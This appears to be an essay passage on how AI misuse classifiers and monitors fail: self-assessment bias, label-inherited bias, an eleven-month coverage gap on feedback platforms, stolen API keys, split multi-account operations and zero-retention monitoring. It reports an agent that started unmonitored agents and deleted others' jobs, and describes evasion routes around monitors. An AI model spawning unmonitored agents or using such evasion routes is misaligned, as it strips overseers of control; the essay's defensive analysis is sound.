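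An experiment could settle whether the bias carries over. Researchers would start with harmful requests that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, and collect both kinds of response to each request. The model would then assess every conversation twice, once through a follow-up question and once in a fresh context, with thresholds set to give the same false positive rate on harmless conversations. The quantity of interest is

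B = (R_fresh − R_follow-up, answered) − (R_fresh − R_follow-up, refused),

where R is recall. Suppose recall in a fresh context is 90% for both groups, and the follow-up question catches 88% of refused requests but only 70% of answered ones. B is then 20 − 2, or 18 percentage points. Comparing responses to the same requests matters because the requests a model answers are usually better disguised than those it refuses.

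A positive B could also arise if the conversations in which the model helped contain a jailbreak that influences the assessment too. To separate the two causes, the researchers could replace the model's harmful answer with an equally harmful one from another model and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. If recall on the follow-up question recovers, the model's own authorship was the cause, but if recall stays low, the cause was probably the jailbreak.

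The test should use a model already trained for self-assessment, since that training may have reduced the bias. The fresh-context version would need similar training, or its unfamiliar format would put it at a disadvantage. Asking separately whether the request was harmful and whether the response was acceptable would also help, since the bias might affect only the second answer.

### What a classifier can inherit from its labels

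A text encoder doesn't write responses, so it can't have self-preference or self-attribution bias. An activation probe doesn't have these biases in the usual sense either, because it scores the monitored model's activations without prompting that model for a judgment. A language model fine-tuned to return a score, such as Anthropic's Haiku classifier, avoids self-attribution bias because it receives the exchange as a document rather than as its own earlier turns. It could still favour text from models in its family or miss the same problems they miss.

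All of these classifiers can pick up a judge's biases from its labels. Suppose a Claude model labels the training data and correctly marks 90% of harmful responses from other companies' models, but only 80% of equally harmful responses from Claude models. Training with the usual loss pushes a classifier's score towards the share of similar examples that the judge called harmful. If the encoder can recognise Claude's style, the classifier will learn to score harmful responses from other companies' models at about 0.9 and those from Claude models at about 0.8.

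At a threshold of 0.5, the encoder flags both groups, so this makes no difference. At 0.85, which a company might choose to avoid false alarms, it would miss the harmful Claude responses. Real scores vary more, but a high threshold can still turn a mild preference in the labels into a large gap in recall. If the encoder can't recognise Claude's style, it scores all responses a little more leniently instead.

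Shared blind spots are worse, because no reasonable threshold will catch a kind of harmful response that the judges almost always label harmless. Labels from judges at several companies help only where those judges disagree.

A classifier doesn't have to copy every mistake in its training labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, then looked at test cases that the small model got wrong but a large model trained on correct labels got right. The large models trained on the small model's labels still got 71.9% of these cases right, because they could draw on their existing knowledge. An encoder with 150 million parameters trained on a much larger judge's labels has far less knowledge to correct those labels with.

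Self-attribution bias can reach a classifier only through labels collected in the original conversation. If a company treated every conversation that self-assessment left unflagged as harmless training data, the classifier would learn to pass harmful conversations in which the model had helped and then failed to flag its own actions. Having people check the flagged conversations wouldn't fix this, because the errors are in the unflagged ones. Labelling in a fresh context avoids the problem.

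To correct for family preference, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest using a panel of judges from different model families, or using human ratings to estimate how much a judge inflates its own family's scores and subtracting that amount. A company could also have people label a sample of responses and calculate the classifier's miss rate for each model that wrote them. If the classifier misses a larger share of harmful responses from the judge's family than of equally harmful responses from other families, the judge's labels are a likely cause.

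## Traffic and patterns that a per-response classifier does not see

Recall and the false positive rate measure how a classifier performs on the individual exchanges it scores. Neither figure reflects harm from exchanges that never reach the classifier, or from a series of exchanges that are harmless individually but harmful together. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a large failure in which exchanges did not reach the classifier. To address harm spread across a series, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun offering monitoring for patterns across many requests.

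### Eleven months without a classifier

Like other developers, Anthropic pays people to converse with its language models and rate the responses, on what it calls human feedback platforms. According to Constantin's account of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating fixed answers.

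The cause was a single setting that gave traffic from the platforms a label meant only for internal use. The label switched off both blocking and logging. A company may have good reason to exempt its own researchers from blocking, since they need to study harmful responses. But without logs, the exchanges never reached the later checks or the people who review flags, and anyone looking for them afterwards had to go back to the raw transcripts.

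In May 2025, Anthropic described a deliberate exemption for some users. Its staff vetted these users by hand, checking that their organisations were legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. Outside vendors did the vetting for the feedback platforms, and many had no screening that could have kept out a would-be weapon maker. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

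After discovering the gap, Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could serve both good and bad purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

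This is reassuring, but reading the transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged doesn't reveal how many harmful ones it missed. The random sample was also small. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had contained real misuse, a sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The red-teaming transcripts deserve particular attention because an attacker could have used a red-teaming job as an excuse to ask about weapons.

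Anthropic wrote that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 report. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

In a second failure involving the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a company's models. The key gave them access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. This time, staff had logs to review.

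The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes two more coverage failures from the same document. In one, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. In the other, an employee whose AI use was unmonitored set an agent to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started more unmonitored agents. Anthropic noticed only because the agent accidentally deleted other people's jobs. thezvi comments that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may well have literally gone around them, without a jailbreak.

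### Checking that the monitor is running

A company can include coverage in its estimate of recall. If h_i is the share of harmful exchanges that arrive by route i, and r_i is the classifier's recall on that route, then

overall recall = Σ h_i · r_i,

where r_i is zero if the classifier isn't running. Anthropic's probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in testing. If 5% of harmful exchanges arrived by a route without a classifier, and the probe did as well on the rest as in testing, overall recall would fall from 98.6% to 93.7%. The uncovered route would then cause almost four times as many misses as the classifier's own errors. An attacker who knew about the route could also choose it, so its share of harmful exchanges might be much larger than its share of traffic.

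Counting flags could have exposed the gap within days. The platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day on average. A classifier that flagged 0.05% of them, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured on Anthropic's ordinary traffic, would have raised about 200 flags a day, so a count of zero would have meant that something was broken.

However, the company has to count flags separately for each route. If the platforms produced 1% of all flags, losing those flags would change the total too little to notice. The company also needs a count of exchanges from a source that the same setting can't switch off, such as the records it uses to measure computing costs.

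A more direct check is to send a test exchange that the classifier is known to flag. A program can do this every day on every route with every combination of settings, then confirm that the system blocked and logged the exchange. This takes very little compute and requires no estimate of normal flag rates. But it covers only the routes on the company's list, which may be incomplete. Anthropic's February report, for example, had left out the feedback platforms. Building the list from records of actual traffic is therefore safer than building it from staff memory.

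Blocking and logging should also have separate settings. A researcher who needs blocking turned off rarely needs logging turned off too, and a log lets the company correct a mistaken exemption later.

### Harmless requests that add up

A classifier that checks every response can still miss an operation whose individual steps look legitimate. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies, hospitals and banks. It took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

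The group divided its work into parallel projects, and a lead agent split some tasks among many other agents, so each conversation could contain only a small part of the operation. A company might also ask Claude to look for flaws in its own security product, and a firm that tests clients' networks might ask for a list of exposed systems. The purpose becomes clearer when the same people ask for both and then target organisations that never hired them.

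The group also saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, so that each new session could continue from the last. A monitor that keeps nothing from earlier conversations has less context than the agents it monitors. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. In its description of the case, Anthropic did not say which safeguard first caught the group, so it is unclear how much sooner a monitor working across conversations would have found it.

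A calculation shows why combining exchanges helps. Suppose a classifier gives a weak signal, such as a score above a low threshold, on 2% of exchanges from ordinary customers and 6% from attackers. If the signals are independent, the results are as follows.

| What the monitor judges | Signals needed for a flag | Attackers flagged | Ordinary customers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 1 | 6% | 2% |
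| An account with 10 exchanges | 1 | 46% | 18% |
| An account with 200 exchanges | 12 | 54% | 0.08% |

A signal from a single exchange is almost useless. Over 200 exchanges, an ordinary customer averages four signals and an attacker twelve, so the same classifier catches about half the attackers with very few false alarms. But an attacker who spreads the 200 exchanges over 20 accounts averages only ten per account, too few to reliably tell the attacker from an ordinary customer. The company then has to link the accounts, for example through shared payment details or network addresses.

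Stolen API keys cause the opposite problem, because they put two users' traffic in one account. An attacker with a customer's key uses computing power at the customer's expense and under the customer's name. One campaign in the threat report, against European political parties and media, ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Its operator rotated between the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. To detect this, a monitor has to keep a record of an account's normal traffic and compare recent traffic with it.

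### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

Many companies, especially in regulated industries, use language models under zero data retention, an agreement that the provider won't keep their prompts or responses. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't compare the request with earlier ones. It also can't carry out a review like the one Anthropic did on its feedback platforms, because no transcripts remain.

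Anthropic first responded with a new policy, effective 9 June 2026, that required 30-day retention for its most capable models. Some customers found this hard to accept. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise developed with more than 100 customers. Until the compromise was ready, eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. The public beta opened in November.

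With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. They can also detect agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by breaking into an internal database.

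When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the case contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team retrieves it and investigates. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. When customers reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring.

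OpenAI is testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. OpenAI gives much the same reason as Anthropic, which is that risks from more capable models often emerge over time rather than in a single prompt and response.

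Sending the case to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's key. The customer wants the misuse to stop, and its staff can quickly tell whether anyone in the company was doing that work. If the customer is the attacker, it has no reason to act on the case. An attacker with keys from ten companies would leave part of the evidence in each company's storage. Connecting the parts would require a system that compares traffic across customers.

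Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false positive rates for the new system. These rates would be hard to measure because the company's staff can't read the conversations that led to a flag. Anthropic would need customers to report which cases were real.

The restriction on training also has a drawback. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the findings to update its classifiers and extend its probes. It had found the accounts through automated safeguards and staff investigations. If conversations stay with the customer, misuse found by the new monitoring can't be used to improve other classifiers in the same way.

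### False alarms for scientists

False alarms can do more harm when whole accounts are monitored. A classifier that wrongly blocks a response interrupts one task, but a mistaken ban can cut off a researcher's access to the tool. There are also too many cases for people to examine each one closely. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. Reviewing each for two minutes would take more than 260 hours of work every day.

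More data about an account doesn't necessarily prevent these mistakes. A virologist and an attacker may both set off weak signals in 6% of their exchanges because both ask about dangerous viruses. Data from two hundred exchanges then strengthens the evidence that an account is unusual, without showing whether it is harmful. Comparing the virologist with other virologists would be fairer, but a company may not know who its users are.

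An average false positive rate also doesn't show how unevenly false positives are spread across users. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 0.05% of all exchanges, and biologists send 1% of the traffic but receive half of the wrongful refusals. The system would wrongly refuse one in forty of their exchanges, compared with about one in 4,000 for everyone else.

The biology cases in Anthropic's September threat report show how uncertain such judgments can be. In one, a researcher used Claude in work on making bird flu more harmful to mammals, though a weaker model provided only clerical help. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to do harm and accepted that the work might have had a beneficial purpose, such as vaccine research. Anthropic closed the accounts as a precaution.

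According to McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the users in the report's five biology cases had bypassed regional blocks and tried to hide the purpose of their research. This behavior is suspicious, so the cases were not clear false alarms, but a scientist in a blocked country might hide their location just to get access.

None of this measures how much research false alarms have delayed or prevented. The closest figure is the 85% drop in switches to a less capable model after the Fable 5 update, but it counts only interruptions, not their effects. A refusal that delays one person by a minute may lead another to give up on the tool.

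If the company vetted researchers in advance, it could judge a request partly by who sent it, which would avoid many false alarms. But each exemption creates another channel with no blocking, like the one on the feedback platforms, so exempted researchers' exchanges need logging and later review even more than ordinary traffic does.

### The release pause of November 2026

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI is overtaking people in one field after another, so developers have to slow down enough to manage the risks. Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay also argues that whether someone can use a model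 for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

Better classifiers could reduce both misses and false alarms, but they would not help on a route where no classifier runs. Bug bounty participants are also unlikely to find such a route, because they attack the system that Anthropic gives them.

Amodei also wants legislation to require embedded evaluators across the industry, which could help more with this problem. These evaluators are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and they could check which traffic reaches the classifiers and whether the logs are complete. Anthropic has begun working with them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it did not request one for the August report.
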